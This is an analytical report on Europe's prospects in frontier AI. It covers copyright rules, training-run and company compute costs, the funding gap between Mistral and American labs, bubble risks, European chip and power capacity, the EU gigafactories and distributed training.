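The EU's 2019 copyright directive contains an exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of works to find patterns. Research organisations may copy any work for this purpose if they have lawful access to it. Companies may do so too, unless the rights holder has opted out. For online material, the opt-out must be machine-readable. Commercial labs therefore have to detect opt-outs and exclude the works they cover.

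How much of generative AI the exception covers is still disputed. In November 2025, a court in Munich ruled that OpenAI's models had memorised song lyrics and that the exception did not allow this. American developers rely on fair use, a more flexible defence in US copyright law. In June 2025, two US judges accepted it for training on books, in cases against Anthropic and Meta. But Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle claims over pirated copies, so developers face legal risks in the US too.

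### Who bears the cost of the rules

Many of these rules apply to every developer that sells in Europe. The GDPR covers foreign companies that offer services to people in the EU, and both the Irish intervention and the Munich ruling were against American companies. Since August 2025, the AI Act has also required providers of new general-purpose models on the EU market to have a policy for respecting copyright opt-outs and publish a summary of their training data. According to the Act's preamble, the copyright duty should apply wherever the model is trained.

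Purpose limitation may even hurt American companies more than European ones, because it mainly restricts companies that already hold large stores of user data. Mistral has much less of this data to reuse.

Copyright puts European labs at a clearer disadvantage. Copying is generally governed by the law of the country where it takes place, so a lab that assembles its training set in Texas can rely on fair use, while one that does so in Paris needs the European exception. The AI Act reduces this difference but does not remove it, because a duty to have a copyright policy is weaker than direct liability to authors. European labs also depend more on their home market. An American developer can delay a European launch or leave out a feature and still earn most of its revenue elsewhere.

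Mistral's policy paper proposes a levy on the European revenue of all commercial model providers, including foreign ones, to pay for new creative work. In return, providers would not be liable for training on material accessible on the web. This would suit Mistral because it would replace a legal risk that falls mainly on labs training in Europe with a charge that its American competitors would also pay.

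Apertus suggests that the rules still leave enough text for a large training set. Its Swiss developers trained it on about 15 trillion tokens, as many as Meta used for Llama 3. They respected opt-outs, even for pages collected before the owners had objected, and filtered out personal data. But opt-outs may remove some of the best material, such as newspaper articles, so an equal number of tokens does not guarantee equal quality.

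The legal uncertainty continued into 2026. Experts advising the EU listed training data among the barriers it should address, according to the European Commission's *AI Office publishes frontier AI expert findings on EU competitiveness* (2026). They called computing infrastructure and the energy to power it the most urgent priorities for the next two years. Putting compute first makes sense for data too, because more chips would let a European lab generate, filter and train on more of it, even under the current rules.

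## How much money a frontier developer needs

Computing power is a frontier developer's largest expense. A single training run can be relatively cheap, and Mistral's latest probably cost between $10 million and $20 million. But a developer also has to pay for research, failed experiments and the chips that serve its customers, which is why Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

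### The cost of one training run

Chips remain useful after a training run ends, so charging the run with their full purchase price would overstate its cost. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, charge it only with the value the chips lose in the meantime. They start with the price of a chip and add its share of the server and the network, which together roughly double the price. They then take off about 28% for each year between the chip's release and the start of training, because newer chips do more work per dollar. The loss during the run follows from the same rate:

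run cost ≈ value of one chip at the start × (chip-hours / 8,760) × 0.32

Chip-hours are the number of chips multiplied by the hours each one runs, and 8,760 is the number of hours in a year. The 0.32 is the continuous rate that corresponds to losing 28% a year.

Mistral trained the preview of Large 4 on 3,800 chips for about two months. If the chips were new and cost $25,000 each, or $50,000 with servers and networking, the cluster would cost $190 million to buy. At 32% of the purchase price per year, two months of use would cost about $10 million. Renting the chips for the same 5.5 million chip-hours, at $1.50 to $3 per hour, would cost between $8 million and $17 million. The three further weeks of training before the final release would add about a third.

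Electricity is a small part of the cost of a training run. Cottier and colleagues estimate that it averages 9% of the total, compared with 44% for the chips, 29% for the rest of the servers and 17% for the network.

Staff cost much more. Cottier and colleagues counted the contributors listed on a model's research paper, estimated how much of their time went into it and multiplied that time by typical pay, with a median of $330,000 a year including stock. For the four models they studied this way, staff made up 29 to 49% of the total development cost. The method is rough, because some listed contributors hardly worked on the model. Gemini Ultra, which had the highest percentage, listed 941 people, and GPT-4 listed 284.

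A developer also has to pay for experiments. GPT-4's final training run cost about $40 million, but the hardware cost of its whole development was about $90 million. Cottier and colleagues assumed that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times the compute of its final run. The multiple can be much higher for a whole company, since final runs used less than a tenth of OpenAI's research compute in 2024.

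A developer that buys its own chips also has to pay for them up front. The hardware used for GPT-4's $40 million training run cost about $800 million to buy.

### How fast the cost is rising

Cottier and colleagues found that the cost of a frontier training run had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016, with a 90% interval of 2.0 to 2.9. From this they projected that the most expensive run would cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the cost of the supercomputers grew more slowly, by a factor of 1.9 a year between 2019 and 2025. Much of the difference arises because training runs have become longer, and a longer run uses up more of a supercomputer's value.

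Epoch AI now estimates that training costs are growing 3.5-fold a year. This fits its estimates that training compute grows fivefold a year and that a dollar buys 1.49 times as much chip performance each year. Together, those imply that spending should grow about 3.4-fold a year (5 / 1.49).

Costs for individual models point to a slightly lower rate. Epoch AI lists GPT-4 at $40 million in March 2023 and Grok 4 at $500 million in July 2025, both in 2023 dollars, an increase of about threefold a year. Extrapolated from Grok 4, the cost of the most expensive run would reach almost $3 billion by December 2026 if it rose 3.5-fold a year, or $1.7 billion at the older rate.

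The same list gives a training cost of $10 million for Mistral Large, released in February 2024. If the estimate for Large 4 is about right, Mistral's flagship training runs cost little more in late 2026 than in early 2024, while the cost of the most expensive American run rose more than tenfold. Improved chips and methods gave Mistral a far better model for its money, but its American rivals had those improvements too.

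### The bill for a whole company

Anthropic's compute and infrastructure spending rose from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Business Standard's *Anthropic may spend $750 billion on computing costs as IPO plans advance* (2026) puts the 2025 total at $7.3 billion. Anthropic's spending has grown about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold.

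Anthropic and OpenAI rent most of their computing power, so other companies pay for much of the construction and recover the money in fees. Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion to build and equip, plus $0.9 billion a year to run. The capital spending of the largest American technology companies shows how quickly this construction has grown:

| Year | Capital spending | Companies |
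|---|---|---|
| 2024 | a little over $230 billion | Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle |
| 2025 | $410 billion | the same without Oracle |
| 2026 | up to $740 billion, including plans for the last quarter | the same without Oracle |

The 2024 figure comes from Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026), which also reports that the five companies spent almost as much in the third quarter of 2026 as in all of 2024. The later figures come from the Financial Times, as reported in Banker's *Технологичните компании ще похарчат 725 млрд. долара за изкуствен интелект през 2026* (2026) for 2025 and Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ* for 2026. Part of the money pays for ordinary cloud services, advertising systems and other work unrelated to frontier models.

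In the first nine months of 2026, the five companies' capital spending equalled 2.3% of US economic output. According to Understanding AI, this has no American precedent in the twentieth century, and only the railway boom after the Civil War compares. Analysts expect the five to spend well over $1 trillion in 2027.

### Funding rounds side by side

| Period | OpenAI | Anthropic | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
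| Up to December 2025 | $58 billion in total | $27.3 billion in total | €1.7 billion in its 2025 round, at a valuation of €11.7 billion |
| February–March 2026 | $122 billion, at $852 billion | $30 billion, at $380 billion | $830 million of debt for chips |
| May 2026 | – | $65 billion, at $965 billion | – |
| September–November 2026 | $11 billion | $107 billion from its stock-market listing and private placements | €3 billion, at €21 billion |

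Asianet Newsable's *Why Anthropic’s IPO Might Just Be Juicier Than OpenAI’s* (2025) gives the American totals up to 2025, and Futurum's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (2026) covers the May round. Anthropic's listing in November was the largest in history, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). Anthropic received slightly less than the full $107 billion because its founders sold some of their own shares.

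Anthropic raised about $200 billion in 2026 and OpenAI about $133 billion. Mistral raised €3 billion ($3.5 billion), the biggest equity round by any privately owned European technology company, according to CNA's *French AI company Mistral hits $24 billion valuation in funding round*. That would cover about a month of Anthropic's computing at its third-quarter rate, or less than a tenth of the cost of a one-gigawatt site.

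A low valuation makes it harder to raise large sums, because the company has to give up a larger share of its ownership. Mistral gave new investors about 14% of the company for €3 billion, whereas in May Anthropic gave up less than 7% for $65 billion. If Mistral had raised €10 billion at the same valuation, new investors would have owned more than a third of it.

### Why large rounds are rare in Europe

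Europe's venture capital market is small. Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness, written for the European Commission, put venture investment in AI in 2023 at about $8 billion in the EU, $68 billion in the United States and $15 billion in China. The EU accounted for less than 9% of the combined total.

European venture funds struggle to fill rounds above €100 million. A venture fund usually limits how much it puts into one company, so that a single failure can't ruin it. If the limit is a tenth, a €100 million investment requires a fund of €1 billion, and Europe has few that large. European pension funds and insurers could supply the money, but they invest little in venture capital. Differences in national law and tax also make it harder for a fund to grow by investing across the continent.

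A European company that needs more has to look to foreign funds, industrial companies or public money, and Mistral has used all three. ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-manufacturing machines, led its 2025 round. The investors in its 2026 round included Samsung, the American firm PSG Equity and the Scaleup Europe Fund. The Paypers' *Mistral raises EUR 3 billion, reaches EUR 21 billion valuation* describes that fund as EU-backed and lists the European Commission, Novo Holdings and Santander among its backers. Mistral has shown that a European lab can raise billions, but its record round doesn't mean that several labs could do the same.

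### Borrowing against future revenue

American labs can also get chips and data centres without raising the money to buy them. When Anthropic announced a $50 billion infrastructure plan in November 2025, its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. By August 2026, Epoch AI could trace nearly $50 billion of debt that other companies had taken on to build infrastructure for Anthropic.

Chips account for $34.5 billion of this debt. Investors lend the money in stages to a company that exists only for this deal. The company buys Google's AI chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's payments go towards the interest and the loan. If Anthropic stops paying, the lenders can recover some of their money from the chips. Broadcom, which helps make the chips and profits from their sale, has also agreed to cover most of any remaining loss on $30 billion of the debt.

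Broadcom's support lowers the interest rate on the loan. The largest protected part carries 5.75% interest, compared with 8.5% on the unprotected $4.5 billion, though part of the difference is because the protected lenders are also repaid first. A similar arrangement covers $15.2 billion for data centres, with Google promising support if the company that rents them for Anthropic stops paying.

Mistral has no guarantor on that scale, but Microsoft agreed in July 2026 to spend billions of dollars on computing power from Mistral's infrastructure in Europe. A long contract with a company as reliable as Microsoft could persuade lenders to finance the chips and buildings. However, Mistral cannot train its models on capacity that Microsoft is using, so the deal would help Mistral's research mainly through the profit.

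### The loop from capability to revenue to compute

A better model brings in more revenue, the revenue pays for more computing power, and the computing power helps build a better model. *An update on AI’s most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) describes this feedback loop and tracks it through run rates, which extrapolate a company's recent revenue to a full year.

| Date | OpenAI | Anthropic | Mistral |
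|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | about $2 billion | $0.1 billion | under $1 billion |
| End of 2024 | about $5.5 billion | $1 billion | under $1 billion |
| End of 2025 | about $21 billion | $9 billion | under $1 billion |
| July–August 2026 | over $40 billion | $65 billion | – |
| October 2026 | $50 billion | $81 billion | on track for $1 billion by December |

The first three OpenAI figures are You and Bye's combined totals minus Anthropic's revenue. OpenAI gave investors the October figure and projected $70 billion for the end of the year, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). The two companies' numbers are not fully comparable because Anthropic counts the whole price of sales made through cloud platforms as revenue, while OpenAI counts only its own share.

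When a company is growing fast, its run rate also exceeds the revenue it books over a year. Anthropic booked revenue of $400 million in 2024 and $4.6 billion in 2025, according to Big Technology's *Anthropic’s IPO and Our Collective Leap Of Faith* (2026). It booked $33.24 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026).

In early 2025, Anthropic spent 251% of its sales on computing power, so investors covered most of the bill. According to Hindustan Times' *Don’t expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon* (2026), the share had fallen to 48% by the second quarter of 2026, so sales could cover the computing bill. The share rose to almost 60% in the third quarter, when demand exceeded Anthropic's capacity and the company bought $5 billion of expensive short-term computing.

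If Mistral reaches an annual revenue run rate of $1 billion by the end of 2026, it will match Anthropic's run rate at the end of 2024. Anthropic spent $7.3 billion on computing in 2025, about $2.7 billion more than it earned. To follow the same path, Mistral would have to spend about twice its record funding round on computing in 2027, which its own revenue couldn't cover. The full $1 billion would pay for little more than nine days of Anthropic's current computing use.

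Revenue depends less on capability than the loop implies, which gives a trailing company some chance to compete. Big Technology argues that weaker models are becoming good enough for many products, and quotes SAP's chief executive, Christian Klein, as saying that his company doesn't always need the best one. Some of Anthropic's largest customers, including Meta and Microsoft, have been pushing their staff towards in-house tools.

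Mistral also sells independence from the United States, which became easier in June 2026, when the US government limited foreign access to two of Anthropic's advanced models. Mistral's revenue grew while its models fell further behind, so it evidently can win customers without leading in capability. Its customer base is still small. CNA counts a little over 125 Mistral customers, while Anthropic has more than 11,900 that each brought in at least $100,000 over the past year.

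### Whether American spending is a bubble

The American lead in money would shrink if investors had overestimated what AI will earn. *AI bubble fears grow as megadeals proliferate* (Chivers, October 2025) contrasted $500 billion of infrastructure spending by OpenAI with its $13 billion of annual revenue. Most of the $500 billion must be planned spending, because OpenAI spent about $34 billion in total in 2025. But the plans far exceeded what the company's income could support at the time.

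A year later, the companies that build the data centres were also under financial strain. Google, Meta and Amazon together had $36.4 billion left after capital spending in the third quarter of 2025. In the same quarter of 2026, they were $45.2 billion short. The market value of the four largest builders fell by almost $900 billion after they published their results that quarter. The credit-rating agency Moody's has warned that the spending could weaken the credit of six large technology companies, according to The Daily Upside's *Meta, Microsoft and Amazon Test Limits of Investor Appetite for AI Spending* (2026). Its rival S&P cut Oracle's rating to one step above junk.

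Frontier developers' investors are often also their suppliers. Anthropic planned to sell shares to Google and Microsoft in private placements, and it has promised to spend about $121 billion with Google and $31 billion with Microsoft. Such deals can make demand look stronger than it is, because some of an investor's money comes back to it as sales. A fall in Anthropic's revenue would also hurt Google and Microsoft both as shareholders and as suppliers.

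Anthropic has promised to spend about $895 billion, nearly seven times the cash and short-term investments it held in September. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026) puts the part due within 12 months at about $70 billion, which Anthropic could pay from that cash. The later spending is riskier. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that if the company bought $1 trillion of computing for the end of 2027 and had revenue of only $800 billion, nothing could save it from bankruptcy. In The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei suggests OpenAI doesn't "really understand the risks"* (2026), Amodei adds that a one-year delay in growth would be enough to cause this.

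Revenue has been growing faster than investment. The research firm Exponential View estimates that revenue across the AI industry reached an annual rate of $345 billion in October 2026, 4.2 times the rate a year earlier. Capital spending by the five big technology companies grew 2.2-fold over a similar period. The revenue total may count some money more than once, for example when a lab uses its sales revenue to pay a cloud company. A figure of about $175 billion for June, cited by You and Bye, removes such overlaps but covers only generative AI.

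Exponential View also calculates that Anthropic's revenue needs to grow by only about 2% a month, or 27% a year, until 2030 to cover its costs. Anthropic grew by 47% in the third quarter alone. It had an operating loss of $567 million that quarter, but would have made a profit without a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching donations.

Growth is slowing, however. Anthropic's revenue rose by about 145% in the previous quarter, three times as fast as in the latest one. Among business customers of Ramp, a payments company, the share paying for Anthropic's services has barely risen since July, although customers in general are each spending much more. Investors have also become more selective. OpenAI hoped to raise $30 billion in its latest round and got $11 billion, while Anthropic sold its shares above the planned price range and they rose 17% on the first day.

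These figures are strong evidence that AI has paying customers. A more serious risk than a lack of demand is that the labs and their suppliers have committed to fixed payments that only very fast growth can cover. A company with a useful product and rising sales can still run out of money if its sales grow too slowly to meet those payments.

### What a crash would mean for a European entrant

A crash would make computing power cheaper. Anthropic pays SpaceX about $3.1 billion a month to use its Nvidia chips and can leave the contract from early 2027 with 90 days' notice. If Anthropic left, SpaceX would have to find new customers for capacity that costs almost as much per month as Mistral raised in its record round. A European lab could rent some of that capacity at a discount, and could probably hire researchers from struggling American companies.

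The same crash would make it harder for Mistral to raise money. Investors judge its value partly by what others pay for OpenAI and Anthropic, so its valuation would probably fall with theirs. Mistral's industrial backers also depend on the AI boom, since ASML sells the machines that make advanced chips and Samsung sells memory for AI systems. Mistral has also borrowed to buy chips. If rental prices fell, it would earn less from those chips but still owe the same amount.

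An entrant would therefore benefit most if it had several years of secure funding and had not yet bought much hardware. Governments could provide that funding, because they can keep investing when private investors withdraw. A lab that planned to raise money each year would be badly exposed to such a withdrawal, even though it would need less money.

After a crash, the surviving American companies could buy cheaper chips too. Alphabet and Microsoft have large businesses outside AI, so they could buy unused data centres, or a failing lab, more easily than a European company could. A crash would probably slow progress at the frontier and let a well-funded European lab catch up faster, but American companies would still have the leading models and the knowledge of how to build them.

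## The chips and electricity Europe has

Europe has about 5% of the world's AI computing power, according to the most widely quoted estimate, and no single European lab can use more than a small part of it. Mistral trained Large 4 on 3,800 chips. By a rough calculation, the run took about as much compute as OpenAI used to train GPT-4, which was released three and a half years earlier.

### Counting Europe's chips

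Negele and colleagues put Europe's share at 5% in late 2025. The Future Society's *What compute on European soil might buy Europe* (2026) gives the EU the same share, with roughly 75% for the United States and 15% for China. The 5% comes from a dataset that covers only 10 to 20% of AI supercomputers, so it holds worldwide only if the missing machines are distributed geographically like the known ones.

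Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's future in AI, puts China at only about 5% of the world's H100-equivalents, a third of The Future Society's figure. Some of the difference may be because American companies have built quickly since the older data was collected, but the estimate of Europe's share could be wrong by a similar factor.

*Pooling Europe's compute*, a RAND report by Andersson Lipcsey and Negele (2026), counts about 123,000 H100-equivalents in operation in Europe at the beginning of 2026 and about 1.4 million in the United States. If all confirmed and likely projects are completed, Europe would have around 3.2 million by 2030 and the United States at least 19.4 million. The ratio of US to European chips would fall from about 11 to about 6, while the difference would grow from about 1.3 million H100-equivalents to more than 16 million.

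For training, the ratio matters more than the difference because the compute used for frontier models multiplies each year. At fivefold growth a year, a factor of 11 equals about 18 months of growth, and a factor of 6 about 13 months. The difference matters more for serving users, since each extra chip can answer more requests.

RAND's absolute numbers are probably far too low. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI alone had 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, more than the RAND count for the whole United States. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) gives similarly low figures for October 2025: 1,079,000 for the United States and 79,000 for the other six G7 countries combined.

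Europe 2031 counts much more computing capacity in Europe than RAND does. The known AI data centres in its database reach a total of 2.3 gigawatts by the end of 2026. At OpenAI's ratio of computing power to electricity, that would support about 2.1 million H100-equivalents, 17 times RAND's figure for the start of 2026. Europe is very unlikely to build that much in twelve months, so the two sources must be counting different things. Their figures are better evidence of Europe's rough position than of how many chips it has.

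They also differ on the trend. Europe 2031 projects that Europe's share will rise from about 5% to 8% in 2028 and then fall to slightly below 5% in 2031, when Europe would have over 17 gigawatts out of 373 worldwide. The forecast derives the world total from the chip industry's capacity, so it includes unannounced American sites. But it builds the European figure from known projects, which probably understates Europe's share in the later years. It also assumes that companies and governments will complete most of what they have announced, which could overstate Europe's share.

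### Location, control and use

A data centre in Europe may belong to an American company and run American models. Its chips count towards Europe's total, but its owner decides who can use them. The Future Society notes that such sites might still give European governments bargaining power, because foreign companies that depend on the sites would have a reason to guarantee access to their models. It is unclear whether a government could make that trade in practice.

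European companies are less exposed to foreign decisions when they own their chips than when they rent them. Mistral's chips are all made by Nvidia, an American company, so the US government could stop further deliveries, but it would have much less power over chips already installed. At present, a customer barred from buying a chip can often rent one. In January 2026, the US House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the Commerce Department require licences for using American technology remotely.

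European ownership doesn't guarantee that a lab can train on the chips either. Microsoft will use part of the capacity that Mistral builds in Europe, and other customers rent from Mistral too. Training a large model takes thousands of chips with fast connections between them, all reserved for one developer for weeks or months. Mistral trained Large 4, the continent's best model, on 3,800 chips equivalent to about 9,600 H100s, or about 8% of RAND's count for all of Europe.

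### How much compute Large 4 took

Mistral hasn't published a figure for Large 4's training compute, but the hardware gives an estimate. Mistral says it used 3,800 Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips, and Franzen gives about 4,000 chips and roughly two months. Each chip can perform about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second with 16-bit numbers, a common format for training. Sixty days is 5.2 million seconds. If the chips achieved 35% of their peak speed, the run took

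3,800 × (2.5 × 10¹⁵) × (5.2 × 10⁶) × 0.35 ≈ 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The 35% utilisation is a guess. At 25% the total would be 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and at 45% it would be 2.2 × 10²⁵. The number format matters more, because the chips are about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, which are less precise but good enough for much of the arithmetic in training. At 35% utilisation, an entirely 8-bit run would have totalled 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

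As a check, the formula based on parameters and tokens implies that 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP would be enough to train a model with 49 billion active parameters on 58 trillion tokens. Mistral hasn't disclosed how many tokens it used, but 58 trillion is well above the 36 trillion used for Qwen3, the largest reliable published figure. Training on 36 trillion tokens would take 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which matches the hardware estimate if utilisation was about 22%. Reinforcement learning could also explain part of the difference, since it took up some of the two months. The 8-bit figure is probably too high, since it would imply 117 trillion tokens. A reasonable range for the preview is 1 to 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

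The final version took somewhat more compute, because Mistral continued reinforcement learning for three weeks after releasing the preview. That would add about a third if the whole cluster kept running at the same efficiency. Mistral's own figures show a large gain for such a short period, from 28% to 41% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, the test of command-line work.

Even with the extra weeks, training Large 4 took about as much compute as GPT-4 and about a thirtieth of the estimate for Grok 4. It also took about as much as Large 2, which Mistral released in July 2024. Mistral's training compute had therefore hardly grown in more than two years, so nearly all the improvement from Large 2 to Large 4 must have come from better methods and data.

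The cluster still had more than three times the peak speed of the 3,000 older Nvidia H200 chips on which Mistral trained Large 3. But Journal du Net's *Mistral dévoile Mistral Large 4 et sa recette magique* quotes Guillaume Lample, Mistral's chief scientist, as saying that most Chinese labs use two to three times as many chips as Mistral, and puts the largest competitors at between several hundred thousand and a million. Lample also acknowledges that a shortage of computing power had made it hard to release models more often. The shortage therefore explains some of the long wait between Mistral's releases, which made the European gap look wider.

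### Mistral's next clusters

Companies need a long time to turn funding into computing power. Mistral bought the Large 4 cluster with money from its Series B round. It closed its next round in September 2025, but the chips bought with that money were due only in the weeks after Large 4's launch in October 2026, according to Journal du Net. On that schedule, most of the €3 billion Mistral raised in September 2026 would not produce a model before 2028.

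IntuitionLabs, a software consultancy, reports that Mistral borrowed $830 million in March 2026 to pay for 13,800 Nvidia GB300 chips near Paris, and has also agreed to a €1.2 billion deal for facilities in Sweden. According to IO+'s *Mistral Large 4* (2026), the company plans to have 200 megawatts of capacity by 2027 and one gigawatt by 2030.

The Large 4 cluster drew about 10 megawatts, or 2.5 kilowatts per chip including cooling and networking. That rate gives an estimate of what Mistral could train in two months on each planned stage, assuming the same chip speed and 35% utilisation.

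| Capacity | Chips | Compute in two months (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Large 4 cluster, about 10 MW | 3,800 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ |
| Site near Paris | 13,800 | 6.3 × 10²⁵ |
| 200 MW, planned for 2027 | about 80,000 | 3.6 × 10²⁶ |
| 1 GW, planned for 2030 | about 400,000 | 1.8 × 10²⁷ |

The site near Paris could support a training run as large as the one estimated for GPT-5. With 200 megawatts, Mistral would need almost three months to match Grok 4. The figure for one gigawatt is too low, because chips will improve by 2030. If computing power per watt keeps growing as fast as OpenAI's did between 2023 and 2025, it would roughly triple in four years. A two-month run at one gigawatt could then use about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which is what the frontier trend implies for December 2026.

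These are upper limits, since they assume Mistral uses every chip for one model. The gigawatt is for both customers and research. If customers took half of it, Mistral would have to train for twice as long or accept a smaller run.

### Public supercomputers

The EU is adapting its network of public supercomputers for AI. It has set up 19 AI Factories, which combine a supercomputer with support for companies and researchers, and 13 smaller Antennas connected to them. Bruegel's *Catch-up with the US or prosper below the tech frontier?* (2024) argued that this infrastructure was not suited to building AI models.

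The Swiss model Apertus shows that a public supercomputer, in this case Switzerland's Alps, can train a fairly large model. With 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, Apertus took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than a third of the estimate for Large 4. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026) describes the work this required. Scientific computing centres usually handle many separate jobs, whereas a training run occupies a large part of the machine for months and can stop when a single component fails. The engineers had to build a more resilient system around Alps and deal with slow data supply to the chips and the time the chips spent exchanging results.

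Access to Europe's public supercomputers is now a bigger obstacle than their capacity. The European technology-policy think tank interface describes the planned gigafactories, with at least 100,000 H100-equivalents each, as four times larger than the AI Factories. That implies about 25,000 H100-equivalents for an AI Factory, presumably one of the larger ones. In two months at 35% utilisation, 25,000 H100s would perform 4.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, well over twice the estimate for Large 4. But no team gets a whole public supercomputer for two months. *Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC* (2026) finds that individual allocations are too small to train a language model, and that each facility has its own hardware, queue and allocation expiry dates.

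Some of the planned machines are also small. Austria's AI Factory is buying hardware for €53 million, according to the European AI Forum's *EAIF newsletter* (2026). At $50,000 per chip, including servers and networking, that pays for about 1,200 chips, a third of the Large 4 cluster.

### The AI gigafactories

The EU is trying to build on a larger scale with AI gigafactories, which are very large computing sites funded by public and private money. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen announced them in February 2025 as part of the €200 billion InvestAI initiative. The earlier plan that interface describes had five sites and a dedicated €20 billion fund, which would cover about a third of the capital cost. That implies a total of about €60 billion, or €12 billion per site.

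The EU opened its call for proposals in July 2026 with more sites and less money. It offers up to €10 billion of public funding for up to seven gigafactories and expects total investment of more than €30 billion, according to the European AI Forum. Spread across seven sites, €30 billion would average a little over €4 billion each. Applications closed on 12 November 2026, and the EU expects the first sites to start operating in 2027.

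At Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt, €30 billion would pay for about 0.9 gigawatts across the seven sites. Each would have roughly 130 megawatts, enough for slightly over 100,000 H100-equivalents with current chips. All seven together would have less computing power than Colossus 2, the largest American site, had in November 2026.

Poland wants a gigafactory with at least 75,000 AI chips and expects to open it around 2028, which looks optimistic. Its government has committed over 400 million złoty (about €100 million) to secure computing capacity, only about 3% of what 75,000 chips would cost with servers and networking. Nearly all the money would have to come from the EU, partner countries and private investors.

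Private money was a weak point from the start. Most of InvestAI's €200 billion was supposed to come from companies and investors, including €150 billion from the EU AI Champions Initiative, led by the American investment firm General Catalyst. *Can EU's €200B 'InvestAI' Initiative Close Europe's AI Gap*, published in Communications of the ACM, reports that when asked for details in 2025, the group said only that its investors stood ready. The smaller sums in the 2026 call are more believable, but private investors would still have to cover about two-thirds of the cost.

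interface has a more basic objection, that the plan treats a lack of computing power as the main reason Europe has fallen behind. The history of Large 4 partly supports the plan, since Mistral improved a great deal with better methods but had too few chips to release models often. But Mistral is one company. If few other European labs are able to carry out large training runs, most of the new capacity will serve smaller users.

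The EU intends the gigafactories to serve start-ups, researchers, industry and public institutions as well as frontier training. A developer with sole use of a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents could perform 3.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a hundred days at 35% utilisation, about four and a half times the estimate for GPT-5. If the operator divided the chips evenly among a hundred users, each would have a tenth as many as Mistral used for Large 4.

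### Grid connections, permits and power prices

A large data centre uses electricity day and night, so the grid operator has to make sure the lines and substations can carry the extra load. It may have to build new ones, which need land and permits. Other projects are waiting for the same capacity. Andersson Lipcsey and Negele identify slow construction and insufficient power at any single site as the main electrical constraints on European training. The Future Society adds shortages of skilled labour and public opposition.

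Large projects are nevertheless moving forward. Croatia's grid operator has approved the technical design for a €50 billion, one-gigawatt AI campus in Topusko, according to the European AI Forum. In France, the telecoms company Orange and the investment firm Morrison plan to spend €3 billion on 400 megawatts of data centres. Based on Epoch AI's costs, equipping that capacity for AI would cost about €13 billion, so their budget probably covers buildings and power but few of the chips. A site's announced megawatts may therefore be a poor guide to how much computing power it will have when it opens.

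Building where a grid connection already exists can save time. Europe 2031 suggests converting closed industrial sites in Germany and Poland that have connections on the scale of a gigawatt. The Nordic countries have hydropower, France has nuclear power, and Spain and Portugal have plenty of sun. Most European AI computing is in the Nordic countries today, but Europe 2031 forecasts that France will have the largest share by 2031, at 24%, followed by Norway and Germany. Even with an ambitious policy from 2026, it forecasts that most of the extra capacity would open only in 2030 or 2031.

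High electricity prices get too much attention as an obstacle to training. Negele and colleagues find that European prices are significantly higher than American ones. But electricity makes up only about 9% of the cost of a training run, so doubling its price would raise the total by about 9%. The Large 4 cluster used about 14,400 megawatt-hours in two months, which would cost about €1.4 million at an illustrative €100 per megawatt-hour. For a lab trying to keep up with the frontier, waiting a year for a grid connection is much more damaging than paying for expensive electricity.

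Electricity prices matter more to a company that rents out computing, because its customers can compare its hourly rates with those of American competitors. Mistral plans to share its gigawatt of capacity with customers, so expensive power would reduce the profit it could spend on research.

### Training one model at several sites

If no single site in Europe can supply enough power, a developer could use distributed training, which spreads the run over several sites. This is difficult because the sites have to keep their copies of the model the same.

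In ordinary training, the chips work in groups, each with a full copy of the model. At every step, each group processes different text and calculates an adjustment to every parameter. The groups then average their adjustments and update every copy before the next step. For a model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, one set of adjustments takes up two terabytes. If a step took ten seconds, two sites would have to exchange 1.6 terabits a second, which is feasible inside a data centre but very demanding over long distances.

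The sites can solve this by exchanging results less often. Each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps, then sends the others the total change since the last exchange. The sites average these changes, update their copies and continue from the same point. Exchanging every hundred steps cuts the average traffic in the example to 16 gigabits a second. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a paper about how governments could monitor AI training, cites research in which developers needed about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth.

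But the copies drift apart between exchanges because each site adjusts its model to its own text, and the average of several different models can be worse than one model trained on everything. Longer intervals save more bandwidth but allow more drift. Each site also has to be large enough to hold a full copy of the model, and faster sites may have to wait for slower ones. It is unclear how far such methods can keep up with the frontier, according to the same governance paper.

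*Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC* tests the idea by training one model across three public supercomputers: LUMI in Finland, Snellius in the Netherlands and Frontier in the United States. The machines share neither storage nor a network, so each worked on a separate part of the training text. A leasing system assigned the text, so a machine could join late or leave when its allocation ended. This addresses the problem of small, temporary allocations. But the model had only 0.6 billion parameters, about an eightieth of the number Large 4 uses for each token, so the experiment is weak evidence about frontier training.

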